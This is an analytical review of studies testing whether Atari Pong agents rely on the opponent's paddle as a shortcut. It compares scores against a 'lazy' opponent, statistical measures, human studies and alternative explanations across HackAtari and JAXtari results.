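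The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over games. The difference between 16.0 and 18.1 is small compared with that spread, so it isn't good evidence that the lazy version is easier. But a score of 18.1 does show that the altered game works, can be won by a wide margin, and can be learned from the screen by the same algorithm and type of network. The opponent's paddle stood still during rallies in this version, so these agents could not have used it to track the ball, and seeing the ball itself was evidently enough.

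The same study shows how much this control matters. Delfosse and colleagues write that agents trained on the changed games consistently master them, but their results include two exceptions. In Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, these agents scored 0, the same as random play. Agents trained on the original games also scored 0 there, but their zeros are hard to interpret because PPO found no reward even when it trained only on the changed games. People scored very highly in both, so the games were playable but evidently too hard for PPO to learn in 10 million frames. Pong does not have this problem, because agents trained on its changed version did learn to play it.

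Controls of this kind used to take much longer to train. The HackAtari team needed five to seven hours to train one PPO agent. With JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained pixel agents for ten times as many steps in under an hour each, on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical to train control agents for every change on the list. They have to be trained in JAXtari itself, though, because its rewritten games differ slightly from the originals, and an agent trained on one version can't simply play the other.

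### A lazy opponent and an adversarial one

Researchers can also test an agent by training an opponent to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated robots. They froze the policies of agents that had already learned to play well. Then they trained a new opponent with PPO, rewarding it for winning against one of these agents, which they called the victim.

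In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, typical starting position. The runner then won almost every game against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against an ordinary one.

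Hiding the opponent therefore made the Pong agents lose, because they had relied on its paddle to locate the ball, but it helped the runner, because seeing the opponent's strange posture had disrupted its movements. The runner's recovery also shows that a constant, familiar value can hide an opponent without severely impairing the agent, which supports using the same method for object lists in Pong.

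A loss means something different in each design. Gleave and colleagues used a training procedure that searched many possible behaviours for one that would defeat a particular agent. A loss to such an opponent shows that the agent has an exploitable weakness, but the loss alone does not identify it, so they needed the further experiment with the hidden blocker. A thorough enough search may find such a weakness even in a very good player.

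The lazy opponent behaves the same way against every agent, and its behaviour is based on a specific guess about what the agents have learned. It was not trained to win or designed to confuse them, so when an agent loses to it, the cause must be something the change removed or made unfamiliar. This narrows down the cause much further than a loss to an adversary would. Beating the lazy opponent shows only that the agent does not depend heavily on the moving paddle. The agent may have other weaknesses, which an opponent trained against it would be more likely to find.

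## How is the drop scored, and how large is it?

The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had a net score of 19 against the ordinary opponent and −15 against the lazy one. That is a fall of 34 points on a scale from −21 to 21, or the difference between a 21–2 win and a 6–21 loss. The drop is plainly large, but researchers need statistics to compare it with drops in other games, where scores can run into the thousands, and to judge how well a few trained agents represent the algorithm that produced them.

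### Putting scores on a common scale

The usual way to compare scores across games is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{S - R}{H - R}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the average score of a player that presses buttons at random, and $H$ is the score of a reference human. Random play therefore has a normalised score of 0 and the human has 1. The SCoBots paper reports scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. With those values, an agent with a net score of 19 has a human-normalised score of 39.7/35.3, or about 1.12, and an agent with a net score of −15 has 5.7/35.3, or about 0.16.

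Pong is unusual on this scale because nobody can win by more than 21 points. A perfect agent scores only 41.7/35.3, or 1.18, while in games without an upper limit an agent can reach many times the human score. When researchers average over many games, even a complete collapse in Pong can lower the Pong score in that average by only about 1.2.

To describe a drop directly, Blüml and colleagues compare how far the agent beats random play in each version of the game. Let $M = S - R$ be this margin in the original game, and $M'$ the margin in the altered one. The measure is then

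$$\text{PC} = \frac{M' - M}{|M|}$$

They call the result the performance drop, which is confusing because a positive value means the agent improved. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues keep the formula but call the result performance change. A value of 0 means the agent beats random play by the same margin in both games, and −1 (or −100%) means it has lost the whole margin.

Each version needs its own random score because a change can make a game easier for everyone. If the altered game gives points even to a player that presses buttons blindly, the agent should get no credit for them. In the HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues measured −20.1 for random play against the lazy opponent, slightly better than the usual −20.7. With these two figures, the change for DQN is

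$$\frac{(-15 + 20.1) - (19 + 20.7)}{|19 + 20.7|} = \frac{5.1 - 39.7}{39.7} \approx -87\%$$

Blüml and colleagues remeasured random play and got −20.62 in both versions. Using that score, the relative change is (5.62 − 39.62)/39.62, or −86%. The choice of random score hardly affects this result for an agent that started out this strong.

### The interquartile mean and its interval

Very different sets of games can have the same ordinary average. Blüml and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. If an agent wins four of 28 games 21–0 and loses the other 24 by 0–21, the ordinary average is −15, but the middle 14 results are all −21, so the interquartile mean is −21. If the calculation pools individual games, an interquartile mean of −15 rules out this mixture, and a typical game ended somewhere near 6–21.

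With only three agents' averages, the trimming cannot cut a whole result from either end, because a quarter of three is less than one.

The software estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then calculates that set's interquartile mean. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. When the data cover several games, it uses a stratified bootstrap, which draws within each game separately so that every game keeps its weight.

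The meaning of such an interval depends on what the software resamples. If it resamples individual games, the interval shows how much the score might change if the same trained agents played again. It gives little information about new agents trained with the same algorithm, and scores can vary more between training runs than between games.

Redrawing whole agents would address that, but three is a very small number to draw from. The chance of drawing the worst agent all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the "95% interval" runs from the worst agent to the best. Three independently trained agents all fall on the same side of the true median one time in four, so such an interval misses the median about 25% of the time.

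Blüml and colleagues tested each kind of agent over 30 games, ten for each of three seeds. It isn't entirely clear what the seeds refer to. The description in the main text, at least three evaluation seeds per agent, could mean different random starts for one trained network, but the description in a caption is of three separately trained agents. Blüml and colleagues argue that this limited testing is enough to show that the drops are consistent. That seems right for most of the drops in Pong, because no reasonable uncertainty interval would span 30 points. The seeds matter more for smaller differences, such as whether one algorithm copes slightly better than another.

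### Results for six kinds of pixel agent

The 2025 study included two more variants of DQN besides DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA. During training, M-DQN adds a term to the reward that discourages the agent from committing too early to a few actions. i-DQN learns a sequence of value estimates, each building on the one before, so that it can make several updates in a row.

All the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary game. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and took the other pixel agents from public repositories. The performance changes in this table use −20.62 for random play in both games:

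| Agent | Original net score | Lazy net score | Equivalent result of one game | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 21–2 to 6–21 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 21–1 to 5–21 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 21–2 to 3–21 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 21–16 to 8–21 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 21–3 to 6–21 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 21–12 to 21–15 | −10% |

Five of the six agents go from winning to losing heavily. DQN and PPO end up at the same score, even though DQN and its relatives learn to estimate future rewards while PPO adjusts its policy directly. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one learning algorithm.

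C51's percentage drop is smaller than DQN's mainly because C51 started from a lower score, so the percentages exaggerate how much more robust it is. Against the lazy opponent, C51 scored only 2 points higher than DQN. A net score of 5 is also poor for an agent with so much training, since PPO agents in the HackAtari study reached 16 with a twentieth as much.

Those PPO agents, trained for 10 million frames, fell from 16.0 to −12.6, a change of −80% when measured against random scores of −20.7 and −20.1. In the later study, PPO agents trained for 200 million frames fell from 18 to −15, so twenty times as much practice on the ordinary game did not prevent the drop. The extra training may have made the drop slightly larger, since it gives the algorithm more time to refine a rule that works, but the evidence for this is weak. The two lazy scores differ by 2.4 points, which is no more than the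 standard deviation between games in the HackAtari study. The two studies also detect the ball's direction in different ways and may treat serves differently.

Excluding C51 and IMPALA, which already scored low in ordinary Pong, the lazy scores in the two studies range from −12.6 to −18. An agent that has mastered ordinary Pong from the screen will therefore probably win between three and eight points a game against the lazy opponent. The figure of −15 is a fair middle value, but the scores vary too widely for its last digit to mean much.

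### JAXtari's Pong results

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO on 15 of their rewritten games, including Pong. They trained with three seeds for 10 million steps each (40 million frames) and tested on ten games per seed. They chart the change in performance for every game and modification, but print no scores for Pong. They found that performance fell for most combinations of game and modification, including modifications that simplify the game. They also say that agents find the same shortcuts in JAXtari as in the original emulator, but their two examples are Kangaroo and Bankheist, not Pong.

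The paper's summary figures, which combine all games and modifications, are a poor substitute for a Pong score. An interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the results, so it leaves out the lazy opponent result if that is one of the largest drops. Gains in one modified game can also cancel losses in another. In the version of Pong with a bonus for speeding up the ball, for example, an agent could collect a much higher total without playing any better. Delfosse and colleagues partly deal with this cancellation by also reporting the average size of the change regardless of direction. The raw score against the lazy opponent alone would be the useful measure for this test.

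### Why the percentage misleads near −21

A performance change of −86% suggests that the agent has kept about a seventh of its ability. Net score does not measure ability evenly, however, because the game stops as soon as one side has 21 points. If an agent wins each point with probability $p$, and $p$ is well below one half, it collects on average about $21p/(1-p)$ points before the opponent reaches 21. For values of $p$ well above one half, the same formula works with the sides swapped. This gives roughly the following scores:

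| Share of points won | Average net score |
|---|---|
| 2% | −20.6 |
| 10% | −18.7 |
| 20% | −15.8 |
| 30% | −12.0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 15.8 |
| 90% | 18.7 |

The top row corresponds to random play. Near the lowest possible score, large differences in skill change the net score very little. An agent that wins ten times as many points as a random player has a net score less than 5 points higher, while going from winning 30% of points to 50% adds 12.

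DQN's share of points falls from about 91% to 22%. After subtracting the 2% that random play wins, that is a fall of 77%, compared with 86% by net score. Both drops are very large, but DQN keeps nearly a quarter of its advantage over random play when measured by share of points and only a seventh when measured by net score. Neither figure is the correct one, because the formula for performance change gives a different percentage for each way of counting.

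The floor also makes total failure hard to distinguish from near-total failure. An agent that loses every game 0–21 has a change of −101%, only one percentage point below an agent that plays like a random player. With the opponent hidden, agents fell to about the level of random play, and we can't tell from the score alone whether they still hit a few more balls than a random player would.

For a weak agent, the percentage can show a large but meaningless gain. Suppose an agent beats random play by half a point in the original game and by a full point in the altered one. Its performance change is +100%, although it still loses nearly every point in both. Raw net scores avoid this problem, and for a single game like Pong there is little reason to convert them to percentages.

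### What an agent at −15 can still do

In the introduction to the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues write that hiding the opponent or stopping it from moving leaves agents "incapable of catching the ball". This is nearly true for the hidden opponent, but it overstates the result for the lazy one, including their own measurement of −12.6. An agent at −15 wins about six points a game, while a random player wins one every two or three games. To win a point, the agent has to get the ball past the opponent, so it must have returned the ball at least once.

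A short calculation gives a lower limit for how often it does so. Let $q$ be the share of incoming balls that the agent returns, and $w$ the share of its returns that win the point outright. The agent wins a point either with its next return or by returning the ball, getting it back and winning later. If the opponent always returns serves, the agent's chance $P$ of winning a point satisfies

$$P = qw + q(1-w)P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{qw}{1 - q + qw}$$

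Because $w$ cannot exceed 1, $P$ cannot exceed $q$. An agent that loses 6–21 wins 6 of 27 points, so it returns at least 22% of the balls that reach it. The real figure is probably higher, since the opponent returns some of the agent's shots. If half of the agent's shots win the point, it returns 36% of incoming balls, and if only a quarter do, it returns 53%.

A stationary paddle 16 pixels tall, placed anywhere in a field 160 pixels tall, would hit about one ball in ten by chance. The agents do better than that, but they could do so without tracking the ball. A flat shot arrives close to the height at which the opponent hit it, so an agent that lines up with the frozen paddle will return flat shots and miss steep ones.

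### IMPALA, the exception

IMPALA lost only 3 points. If every point were independent, net scores at this level would vary by about 5 from game to game, and the difference between two averages of 30 games would vary by about 1.3, so the drop is probably real. IMPALA was the only one of the six agents that still beat the lazy opponent, although its score in the ordinary game was the second lowest.

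Blüml and colleagues favour the network as the explanation. IMPALA has a more complex image encoder, the part of the network that turns the screen into a compact description for choosing actions. They conclude from their results as a whole that changing the architecture affects adaptation more than changing the learning algorithm does. Across the study's 17 games, IMPALA's human-normalised score fell by 0.5, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the other pixel agents. A better encoder would plausibly make the small ball easier to find and leave the agent less reason to rely on the paddle. But Blüml and colleagues did not test this by giving the same encoder to another algorithm, or the standard encoder to IMPALA.

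They may have run half of that test without saying so. According to the main text, every pixel agent except IMPALA used the standard DQN network, but elsewhere in the paper they describe PPO as having the same type of encoder as IMPALA. If the second description is right, PPO fell to −15 with the encoder that supposedly protected IMPALA, which is evidence against that explanation. If the main text is right, IMPALA differs from PPO in both its encoder and its learning algorithm, and we can't tell from the scores which of them made the difference.

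There is also some doubt about which algorithm trained the IMPALA agents. They came from CleanRL, a project that publishes simple implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms together with trained agents, but Blüml and colleagues do not say which files they used. One of CleanRL's Pong agents has both "ppo" and "impala" in its file name, and its page describes it as a PPO agent. If they tested this one, the table compares two versions of PPO. Knowing the file name would resolve the doubt.

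IMPALA's starting score of 9 is another reason for caution. IMPALA ran on separate software from the other agents, and small differences in how software prepares the screen can make a trained network play worse. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues say that trained agents are too brittle to move directly between independent simulators, even ones meant to run the same game. Such a mismatch could have weakened IMPALA in both versions of Pong, but it would not explain why the agent held up against the lazy opponent. A low starting score by itself would not explain this either, since C51 started even lower and still fell to −13.

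Because the software was separate, the opponent may also not have been properly lazy. If the change had failed to take effect, the agent would have played ordinary Pong twice and scored about the same both times. IMPALA lost points in the altered versions of other games, so the software evidently applied some changes, but it may not have applied the one in Pong. A recording of the opponent's paddle would show whether it did.

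The encoder explanation is now quick to test. JAXtari's standard PPO agent uses the ordinary DQN network and trains in under an hour. Someone could train ten of these agents and ten more that differ only in using IMPALA's encoder, then compare the raw scores the two groups get against the lazy opponent.

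## Do people cope better than agents, in Pong and in other games?

Most agents play badly against the lazy opponent, but a low score in a changed game could mean that the changed game is harder. Blüml and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing agents with people. They look for simplifications, which they define as changes that don't lower human scores. A player who has mastered the original game should keep their score in the simplified one, because it needs no extra skill. If an agent's score falls anyway, something other than mastery must have produced its original score.

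Earlier tests of robustness did not support this inference. Researchers mostly moved trained agents to more complex versions of a game, which people also struggle with, so a drop in score might only have meant that the agent adapted poorly to a harder task.

Comparison with people can rule out extra difficulty as the cause of an agent's fall in score, but it leaves other causes possible. People recognise a recoloured paddle at once, so their steady scores don't show whether an unfamiliar picture is enough to lower a neural network's score.

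### Two studies of human players

In the HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues averaged scores over at least three players per game. The players, who were unpaid, practised randomly chosen games until they felt comfortable. They then played the original version for five minutes and went straight on to a changed version they had never seen. At about four seconds a point, five minutes allows only two or three games of Pong.

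Blüml and colleagues ran a larger online study in 2025, with participants aged 18 to 73 recruited through Prolific. It covered 15 games, with one changed version of each, and each participant played only one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15, with scores recorded in both phases. Each was paid £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in both recorded phases, so nobody could gain by holding back in the first.

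Blüml and colleagues analyzed data from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, excluding those who had clearly stopped playing or had technical problems. Elsewhere in the paper they give the number of participants as 134. Either figure means about nine people per game, a small group for measuring a change in Pong scores.

| Study | Players in Pong | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
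| Delfosse and colleagues, 2024 | at least 3 | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
| Blüml and colleagues, 2025 | about 9 | −15.2 (−18 to −10) | −12.2 (−17 to −6) |

People did slightly better against the lazy opponent in both studies, but neither gain is large compared with the uncertainty. The 2024 figures show standard deviations, and the 2025 figures show 95% confidence intervals, which overlap a good deal. Overlap is a crude test here because the same people played both versions. Each person's change in score would be more informative, but Blüml and colleagues don't list those changes for Pong.

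A rise in score from −15.2 to −12.2 means winning about 30% of points instead of 22%. We can reasonably conclude that beginners do not find the lazy opponent harder, but the evidence that they find it easier is weak.

### Beginners had little to lose

The participants' scores in ordinary Pong are about the same as the agents' scores after their fall. A person at −15.2 typically loses 6–21, as do DQN and PPO against the lazy opponent. In the lazy version, the human average of −12.2 is close to C51's −13 and far below IMPALA's 6. The studies therefore show that people did not get worse when the opponent changed, but not that people play lazy Pong better than agents in general.

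That result is less impressive than it sounds. A score of −15.2 can fall by at most another 5.8 points, so the study could not have detected a fall in people's scores as large as DQN's 34 points.

The test with human players might not have detected people who relied on the opponent's paddle. Agents that appear to rely on it score about −15 when it stands still. A beginner who watched the paddle could therefore score about −15 in both versions of the game, and the averages would look much as they do now.

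Skilled human players would provide a much better comparison. The usual human reference score of 14.6 comes from professional game testers, who played only the ordinary version. Blüml and colleagues avoided such people because they might do well at any video game, so their scores would reflect general skill more than the ability to adapt. That worry is sensible, but researchers could address it without testing beginners, by having ordinary people practise until they regularly beat the scripted opponent and then face the lazy one. If they kept winning, the contrast with the agents would be hard to dispute.

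### Practice, instructions and the order of play

Everyone in the 2025 study played the original first. Beginners probably still improve after 25 minutes, so practice alone could explain a gain of 3 points. Tiredness would lower scores, and Blüml and colleagues suggest it as one reason scores fell in Ms. Pac-Man. Starting half the participants on the changed version would separate these effects from the effect of the change, as would adding a control group that played the original in both recorded phases.

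Participants may also have known about the change in advance. The consent form mentions "unknown changes", and the tasks included identifying the change, but the sample information page for Freeway explains before play begins that all the cars have stopped. If the page for Pong did the same, participants knew that the opponent would stand still. This would not help them hit the ball, though it might help them aim past the opponent. The agents received no such description.

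People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. At 60 frames a second, 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, less than one three-thousandth of the agents' original training, so that much extra practice would probably do little for an agent. Still, the fairest human comparison with a zero-shot test would be each person's score in their first game against the lazy opponent. It should be possible to calculate that score, because the software logged every action and reward.

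These weaknesses weaken the claim that people adapt better than agents more than they weaken the claim that lazy Pong is no harder than standard Pong. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent reached a score of 18.1, which is better evidence for the claim about difficulty. The human scores agree with that result but add little to it.

### How typical is Pong?

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and list 32 changed versions of them, though their text gives the number as 30 in one place. PPO's raw score fell in 26 versions and rose in six. Some of the falls were small, such as from 67 to 63 in Bowling, but many were nearly total. In at least a dozen versions of other games, PPO lost a larger share of its lead over random play than it did in Pong, so the drop in Pong is not unusually large.

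People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games in the human study, while even IMPALA, the most robust pixel agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. This contrast is partly due to how Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes, since they picked ones that made most agents do worse and that they expected not to hurt people. The comparison shows that such changes exist in many games, but not how often a randomly chosen simplification would hurt agents and not people.

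Not all 13 human gains are meaningful. In Boxing, people averaged −2.8 in the original game, below a random player's 1.5, and −0.9 after the change. The formula for performance change counts this as an improvement of about 53%, although people did worse than random play in both versions.

Freeway is a more convincing example. The player moves a chicken up and down across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. When all the cars stand still, people's average score doubles from 17.7 to 35.8, while PPO's score drops from 31 to 7.6 and C51's from 32 to 0. Perhaps these agents have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, so they keep waiting when the cars don't move.

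The agents do not always fail when the traffic stops. In another version, whose name suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the road, PPO scores 39 and C51 scores 34, both higher than in ordinary traffic. IMPALA scores 11 in this version but 35 in the one where most of the others fail. Both versions should be easy for anyone who understands the game. Since different agents fail in different versions, the details of the picture seem to matter, and a single shortcut shared by all the agents is unlikely to explain the failures.

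Simplifying a game can raise an agent's score, depending on the agent and the change. In StarGunner, a shooting game, stopping the flying enemies raised DQN's score from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000, but lowered PPO's from about 29,000 to 4,000.

### Which changes are real simplifications?

The 32 changes do very different things to the games, so a drop does not always have the same meaning. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues sort changes into four groups according to their use: new colours, new dynamics, easier versions for teaching one skill at a time, and new rewards. They place the lazy opponent among the new dynamics. For interpreting a drop, it is more useful to ask what happens to the difficulty and to the source of points. This table does so for nine of the changes, using the scores that Blüml and colleagues report:

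| What the change does | Game and change | People | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes play easier or no harder, keeps the source of points | Pong, lazy opponent | −15.2 to −12.2 | 18 to −15 |
| | Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 to 35.8 | 31 to 7.6 |
| | Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 1,373 to 7,540 | 301 to 9 |
| Changes only the colours | Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 to 10.3 | 391 to 4 |
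| | Boxing, red player | −2.8 to −0.9 | 99 to −1 |
| Removes the main source of points | Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 to 2,431 | 13,525 to 0 |
| | Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 to 12,192 | 1,836 to 0 |
| Adds danger | BankHeist, two extra police cars | 269 to 242 | 1,062 to 0 |
| Changes the layout | Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 to 674 | 7,225 to 357 |

Frostbite is probably the closest match to Pong. The player jumps between drifting blocks of ice to build an igloo, and in the changed version the blocks line up and stay still. People score more than five times as much in that version, while PPO scores almost nothing. The earlier HackAtari study also stopped the blocks from moving, but PPO's score fell only from 313 to 265. PPO agents trained on that version reached 991, so higher scores were possible. The two studies placed the blocks differently and used agents with different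 amounts of training, and either difference could explain why PPO's score fell much further in one study.

Changing the colours of objects doesn't affect how a game is played, but it can still sharply lower an agent's score. PPO's score in Breakout collapses when the paddle and ball turn red, but is slightly higher than usual (413) when the bricks do. Some object-centric agents cope much better. One that receives only a mask of where the objects are scores 256 with the red paddle and ball, compared with 259 normally, and its score in Boxing stays at 96 when the colours change. The pixel agents' failures in these two games therefore come from how they recognise objects, and needn't mean that they misunderstood the rules. Colour can't explain the failures in lazy Pong, where every object looks the same.

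### When the points disappear

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo climbing towards her joey while monkeys attack and coconuts fall. She earns points by reaching the joey, collecting fruit or punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys brought 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the manual, so an agent that learns to stand and fight has learned to do what the game rewards. When the monkeys disappear, the agent loses its source of points, and one would expect it to score 0.

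People do well in this version because they know about the joey. Participants in the 2025 study read a description of their game's objective before they started, whereas the agents received only the score. The human gain shows that the changed game is easy for someone who knows the goal, but not that an agent could have learned that goal from its training. PPO agents trained on the changed game also scored 0 when they always began from the usual start, but they learned to reach the joey when the game sometimes started them on a higher floor. The reward was evidently too far from the usual start for them to find it.

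In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. Without enemies, the only way to score is to bring six divers to the surface, and Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO did not learn to do this even when it trained on the changed game. Removing the enemies also lowers a random player's average score from 70 to 0, a warning sign that the change has removed easy points. In Pong, a random player's average score is the same against the regular and the lazy opponent.

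Delfosse and colleagues originally recommended these two versions for training, so that an agent could learn to navigate before it faced enemies. They are better suited to that than to testing for a shortcut. A lower score in Kangaroo or Seaquest may reveal a gap between what the designers wanted and what the score rewards. Pong has no such gap, because its score rewards returning the ball and beating the opponent, even when the opponent is lazy.

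### When the game gets harder or just different

The change to BankHeist should not count as a simplification. The player robs banks while escaping from the police, and the changed version replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player, though the remaining banks are worth more points. No trained C51 agent was available for this game, and the other five pixel agents all scored 0. People's average fell slightly, from 269 to 242, well within the uncertainty. People clearly coped better than the agents, but the extra police could explain part of the agents' fall in score.

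Ms. Pac-Man is harder to classify, because the new maze requires the same skills in a different place. People's scores fell from 997 to 674 in the 2025 study but rose from 4,592 to 6,149 in the 2024 one, with a very wide spread among players. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the fall may be due to tiredness, or that people may have learned a safe route through the first maze that didn't work in the second, which would be a form of overfitting.

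The human evidence is divided, so agents trained on the new maze are a better guide to its difficulty. In the HackAtari study, PPO agents trained and tested on the new maze scored 2,228, about the same as the 2,312 scored by PPO agents trained and tested on the original. Agents trained on the original maze scored only 456 on the new one. The new maze is therefore not much harder for PPO to learn, and the drop must come mostly from what the agents had learned in the original maze.

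Blüml and colleagues conclude from their descriptions and their human study that all 15 changes can be treated as simplifications. This conclusion is too strong for BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man, where people did not improve. It is also misleading for Kangaroo and Seaquest, where the game became easier for people but the agents lost their source of points.

### The wider test in JAXtari

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues extended the test to eight games that were not in the 2025 study, including Tennis, Asteroids and Enduro. Its other seven games, including Pong, Freeway and Kangaroo, appear in both studies. PPO's scores also fell after some changes that only swapped the images of objects and didn't affect play. JAXtari changes the rules in its own code, so these results make it less likely that the earlier drops came from rewriting the memory of the original games.

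The paper includes no human players, however, so for the eight new games the only evidence that a change makes play easier is the description of the change. Many of the available changes clearly don't make play easier. One hides the upper two thirds of the screen in Beamrider behind fog, and another makes the ship in Gravitar use fuel five times as fast. In Seaquest, a change to the reward punishes the player for shooting, which alters the goal.

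Because not every change to a game makes a meaningful test, Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing simplifications from harder versions. Their summary figures don't make these distinctions, so readers can't tell from them how often PPO fails when a game gets easier.

Some games provide little evidence however they are grouped. Montezuma's Revenge, a maze of rooms with very few rewards, is so difficult for standard algorithms that a trained agent may have almost no score to lose. Tennis, like Pong, has a ball and a scripted opponent, but its "lazy enemy" change only makes the opponent move more slowly, so the opponent's position may still help an agent find the ball.

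## Does the drop prove that the agent was following the paddle?

The Darmstadt group attributes the drop to agents using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. At least three other causes could lower the score. The network may respond badly to a combination of positions that didn't occur in training. The agent may have memorised particular rallies, which the frozen paddle disrupts. Or the lazy opponent starts each move from an unusual place, so it may send back balls that the agent can't handle. Several of these causes could act together, in different proportions in different agents.

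### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations predict some loss against the lazy opponent, so that test can't separate them. They differ more over the other ways of changing the opponent:

| Explanation | Lazy | Hidden | Random while the ball approaches the agent | Shifted sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle as stand-in for the ball | large drop | large drop | large drop | little change |
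| Unfamiliar positions | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| Memorised rallies | drop once a return differs | little change, if the agent recognises the moment from the ball | large drop | drop, because the timing changes |
| Altered rallies | some drop | no change | some drop | some drop |

Delfosse and colleagues' agents fell to about the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. A hidden opponent still plays as usual, so altered rallies can't explain this drop, though they could explain part of the loss against the lazy opponent.

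The closest result to a random-opponent test comes from Neuwirth and Riley's home-made Pong. Their agents played no better than chance against a paddle that wandered while the ball approached the agents. Neuwirth and Riley suggest that the agents had used the paddle as a clue to the ball's position, but they also attribute poor play against new opponents to "new states" that had never appeared in training. They don't try to choose between the two explanations, and their result fits either.

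A shifted opponent would help most, because its paddle still tracks the ball but is in an unfamiliar column of the screen. Two changes in JAXtari only alter colours, giving the agent a red paddle or the screen a navy blue background. They would provide a baseline for how easily a new picture disrupts a Pong agent's play. However, Delfosse and colleagues report no Pong scores for any of these changes.

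### A toy model of partial reliance

The stand-in explanation also comes in degrees. The following model is an illustration, not a description of any real network. Suppose the agent aims the middle of its 16-pixel paddle at a weighted average of two heights:

$$\text{target} = w\,e + (1-w)\,b$$

Here $b$ is the height of the ball when it arrives, $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle, and $w$ is the agent's reliance on that paddle, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The agent's target is $w\,|e-b|$ pixels away from the ball, and the agent hits the ball if that distance is at most 8 pixels.

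If the ordinary opponent trails the ball by 3 pixels, the error is $3w$ pixels, which is at most 3. Every agent from $w=0$ to $w=1$ returns the ball, so they all score almost the same in training.

If the ball is at 60 and the frozen opponent is at 120, the error is $60w$, and the agent misses whenever $w$ is above 8/60, or about 0.13. An agent that takes 86% of its aim from the ball therefore misses this shot, as does one that ignores the ball completely.

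Over a whole game, slight reliance costs less than complete reliance, because the gap between ball and paddle varies. Suppose that the two heights are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 156 pixels. For $w$ above about 0.05, the agent then returns this share of balls:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{8}{156\,w}\right)^2$$

| Reliance on the paddle ($w$) | Share of balls returned |
|---|---|
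| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.13 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 or less | 100% |

An agent with a net score of −15 returns at least 22% of the balls that reach it, and about 53% if only a quarter of its shots win the point. In this model, those return rates imply a $w$ of about 0.44 and 0.16, respectively, so an agent could lose 6–21 to a lazy opponent while still aiming mostly by the ball. Complete reliance on the paddle would produce a score of −18.7 at best, and i-DQN, at −18, is the only pixel agent close to that. These values of $w$ shouldn't be taken literally, because flat shots arrive near the height where the opponent hit them, and with smaller gaps a higher $w$ would give the same score.

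A real network need not combine the two heights by any fixed rule either. In training, $b$ and $e$ are nearly equal when the ball is heading for the agent, so training doesn't correct what the network does at those moments if the two heights are far apart. A network that behaves sensibly when the heights are close but erratically when they aren't would therefore earn as much reward in training as one that goes to the ball or one that goes to the paddle. A low score against the lazy opponent rules out only the network that goes to the ball.

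*Explore-Go* (2024) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in general. In its illustrative example, a policy trained to be optimal on only a few states will probably overfit to a correlation between them involving the background colour, and is then unlikely to work where the colour is new. On this view, the stand-in and unfamiliar-positions explanations overlap, because fitting a correlation in old situations can make a network do badly in new ones. The two explanations still predict different paddle movements, which can't be seen from the score.

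### Memorised play

The Pong agent that Weitkamp and colleagues studied probably repeated a memorised routine. A 2018 revision of the Arcade Learning Environment made this much harder by introducing sticky actions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a custom Pong with two balls and randomises their first direction to stop an agent from memorising a sequence of actions.

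The agents in the lazy opponent tests did not all train under the same conditions. The DQN and C51 agents come from a public collection described on Bitdefender's *pretrained atari agents* page, which lists a "classic" and a "modern" training protocol. The protocols differ in how they add randomness and how they treat the loss of a life, but only the randomness matters in Pong. The modern protocol uses sticky actions, while the classic one, which dates from 2015, normally adds only a random wait at the start of each game. According to Bitdefender, C51 trained on the classic protocol. The collection has DQN agents trained on each protocol, but only the modern ones come in three training runs, so researchers probably tested those.

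This contradicts the 17-game study, in which Blüml and colleagues write that all their agents trained with sticky actions. It also offers a simple explanation for C51's poor score of 5 in ordinary Pong, since the test would have exposed C51 to a kind of randomness that was absent from its training.

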